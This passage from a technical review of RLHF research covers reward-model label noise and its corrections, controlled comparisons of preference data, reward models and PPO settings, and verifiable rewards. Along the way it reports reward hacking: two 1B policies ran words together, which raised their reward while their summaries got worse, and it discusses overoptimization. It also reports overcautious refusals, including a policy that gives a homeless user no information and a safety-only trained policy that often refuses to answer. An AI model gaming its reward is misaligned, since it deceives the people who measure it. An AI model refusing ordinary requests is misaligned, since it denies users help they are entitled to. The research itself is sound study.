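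Learned thresholds also seemed to make errors much smaller. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model made 433 errors on RewardBench, with an average gap of 3.8 in the wrong direction. The threshold model made 282, with an average gap of 0.5. Part of the difference in gaps may reflect scale, because the method penalises large thresholds, which tends to keep all its scores close together. Dividing the size of each model's errors by its typical gap on correct pairs would be a fairer comparison.

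### PPO against the corrected reward models

The Fudan group's full comparison covered an ordinary reward model and four variants: flipping, margins, flipping with margins, and smoothing with margins. In the smoothing variant, the group smoothed labels only for pairs with negative preference strength. The group measured accuracy on the original held-out labels, on GPT-4's labels for the same pairs, and on the pairs where the two sets of labels agreed.

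On the original labels, the ordinary and margin-only models scored highest. Their accuracy peaked after about 4,500 training steps and then fell, and it fluctuated on the other two tests. The three variants that corrected labels were steadier on all three tests. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ordinary and margin-only models had fitted the label noise, which was also present in the original test labels. If so, choosing a reward model by its accuracy on those labels would favour models that had fitted the noise.

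The PPO runs omitted the KL penalty so that it would not hide differences between the reward models. The policies trained against the ordinary and margin-only reward models moved away from the SFT model quickly and erratically late in training, and their perplexity (how surprising their text is to a language model) fluctuated. With the corrected reward models, the distance from the SFT model grew at a steady rate. Steadier training is useful in practice, but it doesn't by itself mean that the responses were better.

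GPT-4 Turbo then compared the resulting policies on 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and 100 ordinary ones. All four variants clearly improved harmlessness over the ordinary reward model, and improved helpfulness by less. In one example, a homeless user says they want to live in a Walmart. The SFT model gives tips on staying unnoticed, and the policy from the ordinary reward model refuses to give any information. The policy from the smoothed model advises against it and suggests local organisations that could help the user find shelter.

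Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmlessness labels were especially noisy, and that learning to be helpful and harmless at once may cause conflicts. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because the margin-only variant also improved harmlessness, even though it corrected no labels and appeared to fit the noise about as much as the ordinary model did.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast without changing any labels. They sorted HH-RLHF pairs into three groups by their loss during reward model training. The loss was low and steady for robust pairs, high for non-robust pairs, and fluctuating for ambiguous pairs. They trained each reward model on half the dataset, drawn from a single group, and then used these models to train policies. GPT-4 compared the policies' answers with SFT reference answers.

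| Pairs used for the reward model | Helpfulness: wins | Helpfulness: losses | Harmlessness: wins | Harmlessness: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust half | 40.7% | 21.6% | 64.3% | 17.7% |
| Whole dataset | 32.0% | 25.0% | 40.3% | 20.7% |
| Non-robust half | 20.3% | 30.0% | 34.0% | 20.0% |
| Ambiguous half | 25.3% | 47.4% | 23.3% | 18.0% |

Discarding half the data raised the share of wins by about nine points for helpfulness and 24 for harmlessness. This is fairly direct evidence that the choice of pairs limited the policy and that more labels are not always better. Whether the discarded labels were wrong is less clear. A reward model trained on the discarded, non-robust half still produced a policy that won more harmlessness comparisons than it lost, which would not happen if most of those labels were reversed. Because the discarded group made up half the dataset, it probably included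 many correctly labeled pairs.

### Contrastive learning and MetaRM

The Fudan group tried two further methods that do not change the labels. Both are meant to help a reward model tell similar responses apart.

Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar internal representations to versions of the same text and different ones to different texts. The variant that worked best, SimCSE, runs each response through the reward model twice, with different parts of the network randomly switched off each time. An extra term in the loss makes the two representations more similar to each other and less similar to those of other responses. PPO was more stable with the resulting reward model, and the policy was slightly better overall.

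MetaRM deals with changes in the policy's responses during PPO. It takes several unlabelled responses to each prompt from the current policy and measures how far apart the reward model scores them. Each training step first adjusts the reward model's weights temporarily to spread those scores further apart. It then calculates the usual preference loss at the adjusted weights and uses the result to update the original weights. This gives more influence to labelled pairs that also help separate the policy's new responses.

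Wang and colleagues alternated MetaRM with rounds of PPO. In human comparisons with the SFT model on harmlessness, the policy won 48% and lost 20% after one round, and won 72% and lost 6% after three. After a fourth round, its win rate fell to 68%. The best policy also beat ordinary PPO, with 58% wins and 18% losses on harmlessness, and 67% wins and 5% losses on helpfulness. The extra rounds may account for some of that lead.

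MetaRM is much cheaper than collecting new labels, but it can't replace them. It uses unlabelled responses only to push the reward model towards larger differences in score, without any information about which response is better. If the reward model has begun to favour a flaw, MetaRM could increase the score advantage of responses with that flaw. The decline in the fourth round, when the reward was still rising, is consistent with this.

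### Errors that the votes miss

The ten reward models used for voting were all trained on the labels they were used to check, and differed only in the order of their training data. This matters little for random errors, because the correct labels outnumber them. Zhang and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels in a dataset and trained an ordinary reward model on it. Among the 40% of pairs with the highest loss, 78% had reversed labels. Flipping all the labels in that group would correct 31 of every 100 labels in the dataset and make nine others wrong, lowering the error rate from 40% to about 18%.

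Voting among reward models works best on random labeling errors. It can entrench errors that depend on the example, which do more harm to the ranking. If annotators usually prefer responses with invented links, all ten reward models will learn to prefer them too. The preference strength will then be negative for the few pairs in which an annotator noticed the problem, and flipping those labels will replace correct ones with wrong ones.

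The reliance on GPT-4 is a further weakness. GPT-4 supplied the labels that supported the preference strength measure and two of the three accuracy tests, and a later version judged the final policies. It did not choose which labels to flip, so the method does not simply reproduce its preferences. But if the ten voting reward models and GPT-4 both favor, for example, more detailed answers, all of these checks will count added detail as an improvement. Wang and colleagues report that human evaluators agreed with GPT-4 on 91% of policy comparisons, nearly as often as they agreed with each other. Their paper includes human comparisons for MetaRM, but its results for flipping, smoothing and margins depend on GPT-4.

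Finally, an unpopular preference can look like a labeling error. Suppose 30% of annotators prefer brief answers and the rest prefer thorough ones. The voting models will learn the majority's preference, give the minority's labels a negative preference strength, and mark them for flipping. The flipped dataset will be more consistent and easier to learn, and a reward model trained on it will match most people's preferences better. But flipping also removes the evidence that a sizeable group wanted something else, and no accuracy test built on majority labels can distinguish this from removing errors.

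### Two reward models that check each other

Zhang and colleagues designed collaborative reward modeling to avoid the danger of letting a model choose its own training data. Two reward models train side by side. In each batch, each model selects the pairs on which its loss is lowest, and the other model trains on them. The researchers kept 80% of each batch, or 70% when they had reversed 40% of the labels. Before each pass through the data, they sorted the pairs from easy to hard so that the two models would progress at a similar rate.

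They tested parts of the method separately on HH-RLHF, measuring accuracy on RewardBench.

| Method | No labels reversed | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| One model that filters its own data | 71.2% | 70.4% | 67.6% |
| Easy-to-hard order, no filtering | 73.7% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| Two models, no easy-to-hard order | 75.1% | 74.1% | 72.3% |
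| Full method | 77.6% | 76.2% | 74.4% |

Filtering by a second model worked better than self-filtering at every noise level, so the objection to self-selection has some merit. Combining two independently trained reward models reached only 68.8%, which suggests that adding models helps little if they don't influence each other's training.

Much of the improvement came from sorting the pairs from easy to hard, not from removing wrong labels. On the unaltered dataset, the full method gained 11 points, and sorting without any filtering accounted for seven of them. The gain was also about the same whether or not the researchers had reversed any labels. A method can therefore do well in noise experiments because it improves training in general.

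The method takes more computing because it trains two reward models, but PPO needs only one of them afterwards. Two 3-billion-parameter models took slightly more computing than a single ordinary 7-billion-parameter model and scored higher, at 77.2% against 73.0%. The two models can still share a systematic error because they are trained on the same labels.

### Bayesian and optimal-transport methods

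Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, neither flip labels nor discard pairs. They rebuild the score itself as

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k \theta_k(x,y)\,\Phi_k,$$

where $\theta_k$ measures how strongly feature $k$ appears in the response and $\Phi_k$ how much that feature counts in general. None of these values can be negative, and training pushes most of them towards zero. Each is a probability distribution instead of a fixed number, so contradictory labels can make the reward model less certain without forcing it to fit them all.

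Duan and colleagues report less overoptimization than with strong alternatives. They expect the small number of active features to suppress incidental cues such as length, but that will depend on the data. Where length predicts the labels, a reward model limited to a few features is likely to keep length as one of them.

Pan and colleagues look for labels that conflict with those of similar responses. Their method works with single responses, each labelled good or bad, and uses optimal transport, a mathematical technique for matching two sets of points with the smallest total mismatch. One set contains the responses with their labels, and the other contains the same responses with the reward model's predictions. The mismatch is larger if the texts differ in meaning or the label differs from the prediction. The method has to match only a fixed share of the data, so it leaves out the examples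 that match worst, and the reward model learns from the rest.

When a fifth of the labels were reversed, Pan and colleagues' method lowered the reward model's mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. They also trained policies with GRPO for 20 steps. On HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, a Qwen model's safety score rose from 0.727 to 0.745 and a Llama 2 model's from 0.953 to 0.965. These gains are modest given how much the reward model improved.

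The method is designed for labeling errors that depend on the example, but it was tested by reversing good and bad labels at fixed rates. It also assumes that similar texts deserve similar scores. That is often true when scoring tone or safety, but two solutions to a mathematics problem can be almost identical even when only one is right.

### Why one estimate puts the noise in HH-RLHF at 39%

Pan and colleagues estimated the label noise in five datasets to decide how much data to leave out. They used Cleanlab, a tool that flags an example when a trained classifier predicts a different label with high confidence.

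| Dataset | What the original label records | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Severity of harm in each response | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | Rating of each response | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Rating of each response | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Choice between two responses | 39.0% |
| SHP | Which of two comments did better | 47.8% |

The estimates are low for the datasets with a rating for each response and very high for the two with only comparisons between responses. Most of this difference probably comes from the data format the method requires. The HH-RLHF estimate covers 321,600 examples, about twice the number of pairs, which implies that each pair was split into one "good" response and one "bad" one. But annotators judged only which response in a pair was better, so this split would label the better of two poor answers good and the worse of two excellent answers bad.

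This can produce a high estimate even if every label is right. Suppose the quality of responses follows a bell curve and the annotator always picks the better one. A chosen response is below average only when both responses are, and the probability of that is

$$\frac14 + \frac{\arcsin c}{2\pi},$$

where $c$ is the correlation between the qualities of the two responses. By symmetry, the same share of rejected responses are above average. If the two qualities are unrelated, a classifier that knew the exact quality of every response would contradict 25% of the labels. With a correlation of 0.77 it would contradict 39%. A high correlation is plausible for HH-RLHF, because both responses answer the same prompt and often come from similar models.

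The 25% of pairs with negative preference strength is a better guide, since it comes from comparing the two responses in each pair. It isn't a measured error rate either, because it includes correct labels that all ten voters got wrong and leaves out wrong labels that they accepted. Zhang and colleagues put the noise in HH-RLHF at 20% to 30%, but they cite the Fudan experiments for that figure, so it isn't independent confirmation.

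## Controlled comparisons of preference data, reward models and PPO settings

Zhang and colleagues improved a policy by discarding half of its reward model's training pairs, so preference data can limit a policy's performance. Their result doesn't show whether a group with a limited budget would gain more from better data, a better reward model or more careful PPO training. The Tulu 2.5 project is the most direct open test of this question, because Ivison and colleagues varied these three factors mostly one at a time and scored the resulting policies on the same benchmarks.

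The experiments started from Tulu 2 13B, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. The evaluation used 11 benchmarks in six categories: factuality, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction-following. The overall score is the average of the six categories, so the benchmarks have unequal weights. GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, shares the reasoning category with one other benchmark, so a five-point gain on it adds 0.4 points to the overall score. TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, is the only benchmark in its category, so the same gain adds 0.8 points.

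### Fourteen preference datasets

Ivison and colleagues first compared 14 datasets, counting two versions of UltraFeedback separately, by training a policy on each with DPO. The table gives ten of them. Policies trained on the other four had average scores between 56.9 and 57.2.

| Preference data | Pairs | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction-following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
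| Chatbot Arena 2024 | 34,269 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 20,465 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | 9,686 | 56.1 | 90.7 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
| SHP-2 | 500,000 | 62.2 | 90.4 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
| StackExchange | 500,000 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| HelpSteer | 9,270 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| Nectar | 180,099 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
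| UltraFeedback, one overall rating | 60,908 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| UltraFeedback, average of separate ratings | 60,908 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

The averages range from 51.5 to 61.0, but much of that spread comes from the safety scores. The 2024 Arena votes lowered the safety score by 34 points, which took 5.6 points off the average. Ivison and colleagues suggest that Arena visitors tend to prefer more toxic answers. Without the two Arena datasets, the averages span 4.8 points.

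UltraFeedback tops the table with a 4.2-point gain over the SFT model, half of it from TruthfulQA alone. Leaked test questions are an unlikely cause. The researchers used a version of UltraFeedback from which its publisher had removed TruthfulQA prompts, and training on 811 pairs built from TruthfulQA prompts did not raise truthfulness. Factuality barely changed with any dataset, so preference training seems to have affected the model's way of answering more than its factual knowledge.

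How the labels were made mattered more than the number of pairs. HelpSteer did as well as HH-RLHF with a seventeenth of the data. Choosing UltraFeedback's pairs by the average of separate ratings, as with HelpSteer, added 0.7 points compared with choosing them by a single overall rating.

The quality of the responses made little difference. Ivison and colleagues built three sets of 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with responses from the strongest, middling and weakest models in the dataset's pool. The policies trained on these sets had average scores of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, respectively. GPT-4's preferences between the responses evidently affected the policy more than the quality of the responses did.

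### The same data under PPO

For PPO, the researchers took five of the datasets and cut the larger ones to 60,908 pairs. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each dataset and ran the same PPO code with each reward model. They repeated DPO on the same pairs.

| Preference data | DPO average | PPO average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
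| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

The choice of preference dataset changed the PPO average by 6.3 points. Each PPO run also took its prompts from its dataset, so the prompts varied along with the labels. But the preference pairs probably caused most of the difference, because the five datasets rank in the same order under PPO and DPO, and DPO never scores new responses to those prompts.

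PPO beat DPO by an average of 0.7 points across the five datasets, a statistically significant margin. It led by 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning, perhaps because its policies more often worked through problems step by step. It also led by 2.3 points in safety, but nearly all of that came from the Arena data, where DPO had lowered safety scores the most. PPO trailed DPO by 2.5 points in truthfulness.

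### Four reward models

Ivison and colleagues then trained reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, either on UltraFeedback alone or on a mixture of about 260,000 pairs from six datasets. They tested each model on RewardBench and with best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model, then used it to train a policy on UltraFeedback's prompts.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 average | GSM8k after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Overall average after PPO |
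|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixed data | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixed data | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

The best-of-16 averages cover only the eight benchmarks that require written answers, so they are not comparable with the averages after PPO.

Training on mixed data raised the 13B reward model's RewardBench score by almost 19 points, but the policy trained against it was slightly worse. About two thirds of the RewardBench gain came from the Chat and Safety sections. The policy had little room to improve in safety because the SFT model already scored 91.8. The UltraFeedback reward model scored 52.2% on RewardBench's Safety section, close to guessing, yet PPO against it left the policy's safety score at 91.8.

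Dilution may be another reason. UltraFeedback, the best of the six datasets for training a policy, made up only 23% of the mixture. The added pairs helped the reward model on RewardBench's varied tests, but they came from datasets that had produced weaker policies on their own.

The larger UltraFeedback reward model raised the policy's average score by 0.6 points. About 0.4 of that came from a five-point gain on GSM8k, and the other categories changed little. When the researchers repeated the comparison with Llama 3 8B as the policy, replacing an 8B reward model with the 70B one raised the average from 64.9 to 65.8, and reasoning again improved a lot.

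The SFT model solved 46.0% of the GSM8k problems. Best-of-16, in which the 70B mixed-data reward model chose among 16 of the SFT model's answers, raised this to 67.5%, but PPO against the same reward model reached only 51.5%. Although best-of-16 has the advantage of 16 attempts at each problem, the reward model could recognise many correct solutions that the policy did not learn to produce, so the reward model's errors were not what kept the policy at 51.5%.

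The mismatch is reversed on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares answers with its own. The 70B mixed-data reward model was the worst of the four at choosing the best of 16 answers, with a win rate of 19.0%, but it produced the best PPO policy, at 31.6%. Best-of-16 selection can't test a reward model on responses that the SFT model seldom writes, and PPO may have taught the policy to write more of them.

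Two details make the small differences in the overall average hard to interpret. The researchers used a β of 0.05 with the smaller reward models and 0.0325 with the larger ones, so the KL penalty changed along with reward model size. They also report two scores, 62.2 and 61.7, for what they describe as the same setup with the 13B UltraFeedback model. If unexplained variation can reach half a point, a difference of 0.6 in either direction could be chance. The gains on GSM8k are large enough to take more seriously.

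### Prompts that the reward model does not know

PPO needs prompts but not labelled responses, so researchers can target a skill by choosing prompts that require it. Ivison and colleagues tried this for mathematics with GSM8k training problems, with mathematical prompts from other sources, and with 20,000 random UltraFeedback prompts.

With GSM8k problems as prompts, both 70B reward models produced large improvements. The best policy solved 62% of the test problems, 16 points more than the SFT model. The 13B UltraFeedback reward model did worse with either set of mathematical prompts than with the UltraFeedback prompts. Ivison and colleagues suspect that it generalised poorly to prompts unlike those in its training data. The 13B mixed-data model and the 70B UltraFeedback model also did poorly with the mathematical prompts from other sources.

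Here the reward model does look like a limit, because the same prompts helped or hurt depending on which reward model scored the answers. The two largest reward models did best. But the result also explains some of the gap between PPO and best-of-16. The 70B mixed-data reward model was already good at scoring mathematics answers, and PPO on general prompts rarely used that ability.

To improve general ability, the researchers mixed mathematics and coding prompts with UltraFeedback's, keeping the total number of prompts the same. The policy's average score fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points with all four reward models. With Llama 3 8B it fell much further, from 65.8 to 58.9, which is below that model's SFT score of 61.3. Its reasoning score fell from 60.8 to 40.6. This is one run, and the paper mentions it only as a case where mixed prompts did not help, but it is the largest effect the project reports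 from any change to PPO training. The reward model and preference data were the same as before.

### What happens inside a PPO update

Most of PPO's settings concern how it turns one score per response into a change in the probability of each token. A further network, the value model, predicts from an unfinished response how much reward is still to come. If $G_t$ is the reward that actually follows from token $t$ onward, including the KL penalty, and $V_t$ is the prediction just before that token, then the token's advantage is

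$$A_t = G_t - V_t.$$

A positive advantage means that the response turned out better than expected, and PPO makes the token more likely. To keep updates small, it compares the token's probability under the current policy with its probability when the policy wrote the response. With $\rho_t$ as the ratio of the two, PPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big).$$

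Tulu 2.5 set the clipping parameter ε to 0.2. Once a token with a positive advantage is 20% more likely than when it was sampled, making it even more likely no longer increases the PPO objective.

Generating responses took more than 95% of the training time in Tulu 2.5, so the researchers tried generating 512 at once instead of 64, then updating the policy on 64 at a time. By the eighth update, the policy had already been updated seven times since generating the responses. At first, the researchers also calculated the token probabilities and value predictions only once for the whole batch, as most PPO code does. This severely destabilised training because the value model did not learn fast enough to supply reliable advantages. Recalculating the probabilities and predictions before each update solved the problem.

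With that correction, the larger batch cut training from 60 hours to 12 and lowered the average from 61.7 to 61.1. Generating four responses per prompt, in batches of 256 prompts, recovered half of that drop and took 32 hours.

Making more than one pass through the prompts brought no improvement and sometimes caused training to collapse. Making several passes over each batch also destabilised training. The best value of the penalty coefficient β depended on the reward model. Lowering β sharply reduced the overall average with the 13B UltraFeedback reward model, whereas a weaker penalty gave better results with the 70B model. A larger reward model may therefore be useful partly because it is easier to tune.

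The best stopping point also differed between benchmarks. In a longer run with the 70B model, AlpacaEval 2 scores kept improving for three passes, while GSM8k peaked after one pass and IFEval, which tests whether answers follow precise instructions, peaked after half a pass. The reward models had learned GPT-4's preferences and a GPT-4 model judges AlpacaEval, so further optimisation against the reward score kept raising AlpacaEval results while the others declined.

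### PPO techniques with the reward held fixed

Tulu 2.5 changed few PPO settings in isolation. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) started with a basic version of PPO and added three techniques in turn. They normalised the advantages in each batch by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, then raised the batch size from 64, and finally let the reference model in the KL penalty slowly follow the policy instead of staying fixed at the SFT model.

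For chat, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy on HH-RLHF and scored it with an Open Assistant reward model that was not used in training. For programming, they trained a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama policy on APPS, a set of coding problems. The programming reward was 10 if a program passed all the problem's tests and 0 otherwise, so no reward model was involved. The APPS figures are the share of problems solved within five attempts.

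| Version | HH-RLHF, average score | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| With normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| With a larger batch as well | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| With a moving reference model as well | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% |

On chat, basic PPO achieved nearly all the available gain, and the three techniques together added only 0.012. On programming, the same basic version solved fewer than half as many introductory problems as the SFT model it started from. The programming reward was almost free of error, so inaccurate scores can't have caused the failure. With the right settings, training on the same reward produced a policy that performed much better than the SFT model.

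Some settings did affect chat performance. Xu and colleagues got scores between 0.705 and 0.720 on HH-RLHF with β from 0 to 0.1, but doubling β to 0.2 lowered the score to 0.629, a drop equal to nearly half of PPO's gain over the SFT model. Restricting the preference data to one helpfulness subset of HH-RLHF lowered the score even more, to 0.602.

Another data experiment used SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. When Xu and colleagues removed pairs in which both responses were unsafe, the PPO policy's helpfulness score rose from 1.69 to 5.88 and its share of safe answers fell from 99.5% to 92.6%. When they also removed pairs in which both responses were safe, helpfulness fell to −8.04. The remaining pairs trained the reward model only on safety, and the policy often refused to answer.

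### Identical settings, different outcomes

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's summarisation project with open Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each size from four random seeds and documented 25 details of the pipeline.

Several of these details prevent errors that would give PPO meaningless numbers. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, has to stay off. Otherwise, two calculations on the same text give different probabilities, and the ratio $\rho_t$ is wrong before any update. If the token that ends a response is also used for padding, the SFT model may never learn to stop. Because the reward model learns to score a response only at its final token, an unfinished response has no valid score, so the code gives it a fixed low one. Huang and colleagues explain why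 each of these details matters but do not measure the effect of leaving any of them out.

Reward whitening, which rescales the rewards in each batch to a standard spread, was the only PPO setting tested separately. Policies trained with it wrote shorter summaries and won fewer comparisons. Among summaries of similar length, whitening made little difference to the win rate.

The study's most informative result may be the failure of two of its four 1B policies, which learned to run words together without spaces. They reached higher reward than the other two, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The best 6.9B policy won nearly 80% of the same comparisons.

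All four 1B runs used the same settings but different random seeds. Huang and colleagues retrained the SFT model and the reward model for each run, so the seed affected those too. The 1B reward models matched 62.8% of held-out labels, compared with 68.9% for the 6.9B ones, and agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs. Weak reward models may have made the failures more likely, though the policies were weaker too and two of the four runs did not fail.

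### Simpler algorithms than PPO

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, asked whether chat training needs an algorithm as complex as PPO. PPO comes from settings such as games, where a policy starts out random and a large update can ruin it. A language model already writes sensible text after supervised fine-tuning, so they expected its updates to be much more stable.

They tested this by taking PPO apart. Clipping affected fewer than 5% of cases in a typical batch, and removing it did no harm. Relying less on the value model's predictions and more on the final reward also improved training. They then replaced the value model with a method called RLOO, which samples $k$ responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward $R$ with the average of the others:

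$$A_i = R(y_i) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R(y_j).$$

Suppose four responses have rewards of 1.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other three. The first response's advantage is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, and the last one's is 0.2 − 0.73 = −0.53. Training then makes each response more or less likely as a unit.

For each combination of dataset and base model, every method except DPO used the same reward model. The table gives win rates, judged by GPT-4, against the reference summaries or HH-RLHF's chosen responses.

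| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | HH-RLHF, Pythia 6.9B | HH-RLHF, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| PPO reduced to a plain policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

With the Llama policy, changing only the algorithm, from PPO to RLOO, doubled the win rate. The suspiciously poor PPO result weakens this as evidence against a ceiling set by the reward model. On HH-RLHF, the Llama policy trained with PPO wrote 16.5 tokens on average, compared with about 60 for RLOO. When asked why it hurts to stretch too hard, it answered in one short sentence. A GPT-4 judge is likely to mark down such brief answers, and better PPO settings might have prevented them. RLOO with four responses per prompt also learned from more text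 than PPO.

Other groups' results support the suspicion. PPO trailed DPO by 30 points in the Llama experiment, but in Xu and colleagues' comparison on HH-RLHF, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer 42% of the time and DPO's 30%. In Tulu 2.5, the two were level on that dataset. The base models and judging methods differed, but such large differences in results suggest that the quality of a PPO implementation can determine whether PPO looks better or worse than DPO.

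Ahmadian and colleagues also added random noise to the reward model's scores during training. RLOO's reward dropped only moderately, even when the noise was large. Such noise partly cancels out, as random label errors do.

### Whether reward models outweighed PPO settings

One meaning of "ceiling" is that the reward model matters more to a chat model than the way a group runs PPO. The measured effects below are from the Tulu benchmarks, all with the 13B Llama 2 policy.

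| What changed | Overall average | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data under DPO, worst to best | 51.5 to 61.0 | +9.5 |
| Preference data under PPO, worst to best | 55.9 to 62.2 | +6.3 |
| DPO to PPO, mean over five datasets | – | +0.7 |
| 13B to 70B reward model, UltraFeedback | 62.2 to 62.8 | +0.6 |
| UltraFeedback to mixed data, 13B reward model | 62.2 to 61.6 | −0.6 |
| UltraFeedback to mixed prompts, 70B reward model | 62.8 to 62.4 | −0.4 |
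| Batch of 64 to 512 responses | 61.7 to 61.1 | −0.6 |
| Two reported scores for the same setup | 62.2 and 61.7 | −0.5 |

Ivison and colleagues rank preference data first by size of effect, followed by the choice of algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. Data's lead is secure, but the order of the other three is uncertain because their effects are about as large as the gap between two scores for the same setup.

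The ranking in Tulu 2.5 does not include PPO settings. The researchers chose their settings in pilot runs and then kept most of them fixed. They list how their code differs from four other open implementations, for example in starting the value model from the reward model, but they did not test most of these choices separately. Tulu 2.5 therefore provides little evidence that reward models mattered more than PPO settings. Batch size, the only setting with a published score, had the same effect as changing the reward model.

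Under PPO, preference labels reach the policy only through the reward model's scores, so the ranking does not show that the reward model is unimportant. Training the same 13B network as a reward model on UltraFeedback instead of Chatbot Arena votes led to a policy that scored 6.3 points higher. The reward model's size and its RewardBench score mattered little. Even if a group has good reason to think its reward model is limiting its policy, a larger one may not help much.

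The effect of a setting depends on whether training is already working. Stale probabilities, too many passes through the data, unnormalised advantages on programming problems and a badly chosen β each caused collapse or lost a large part of PPO's benefit. These failures can change results more than any measured effect of a reward model, and most have detectable signs, such as unstable rewards or a policy drifting rapidly from the SFT model. Once a run is stable, further refinements add little on chat. Xu and colleagues' three techniques added 0.012 to a gain of 0.174, and an eightfold change in batch size shifted the Tulu average by 0.6 points.

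Published comparisons mostly describe runs that worked, so they understate how much PPO settings matter to a group starting out. It makes sense for such a group to copy a stable configuration first, then adjust β for its reward model, and then spend its remaining budget on preference data.

### Checkable rewards in Tülu 3

In the same institute's next project, *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained chat models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters from Llama 3.1. They used DPO to teach preferences and reserved PPO for tasks where software can check the answer.

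PPO's compute requirements were a main reason for choosing DPO. In an early test with UltraFeedback, the SFT model averaged 55.7, the better of two PPO runs 55.5, and the best run with a version of DPO that adjusts for length 57.3. PPO with UltraFeedback had raised the Tulu 2 policy by more than five points, so the value of a dataset seems to depend on the model trained on it, although the two projects used different benchmarks. In a later comparison on the same prompts, PPO scored slightly below DPO and took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one.

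Lambert and colleagues did not tune the reward model for that comparison, and they acknowledge that more work on it might have improved PPO. They were reluctant to tune it because they had concluded, partly from Tulu 2.5, that a higher score on a reward model benchmark does not reliably lead to a better policy. Without a trustworthy test, each change to the reward model requires another PPO run to find out whether it helped.

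Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as they call the new stage, keeps PPO and the KL penalty but replaces the learned score with a check:

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} 10 & \text{if the answer is correct,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For about 15,000 mathematics problems, the program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. For another 15,000 prompts, it tests whether the response obeys a stated constraint, such as a minimum number of words. Neither check rewards length, tone or confidence unless the prompt asks for it.

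| Model | Benchmark | After DPO | After checkable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | GSM8k | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| 8B | MATH (competition problems) | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| 8B | IFEval | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| 8B | Safety | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| 8B | Overall average | 64.4 | 64.8 |
| 70B | Overall average | 75.9 | 76.0 |
| 405B | MATH | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| 405B | Overall average | 79.6 | 80.7 |

The gains were mostly in the skills that the software checked. At 405 billion parameters, the DPO stage raised the average by 2.1 points, and the checkable rewards then added about half as much. Removing the reward model's errors therefore did not greatly improve general ability, though the prompts covered only mathematics and precise instructions.

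On GSM8k, where answers can be checked exactly, Lambert and colleagues compared using the answer check alone as the reward with adding a reward model's score to it. The check alone gave better results, and adding the score made the overall averages more erratic. The reward model was still useful as a starting point for PPO's value model, where it worked better than the DPO model.

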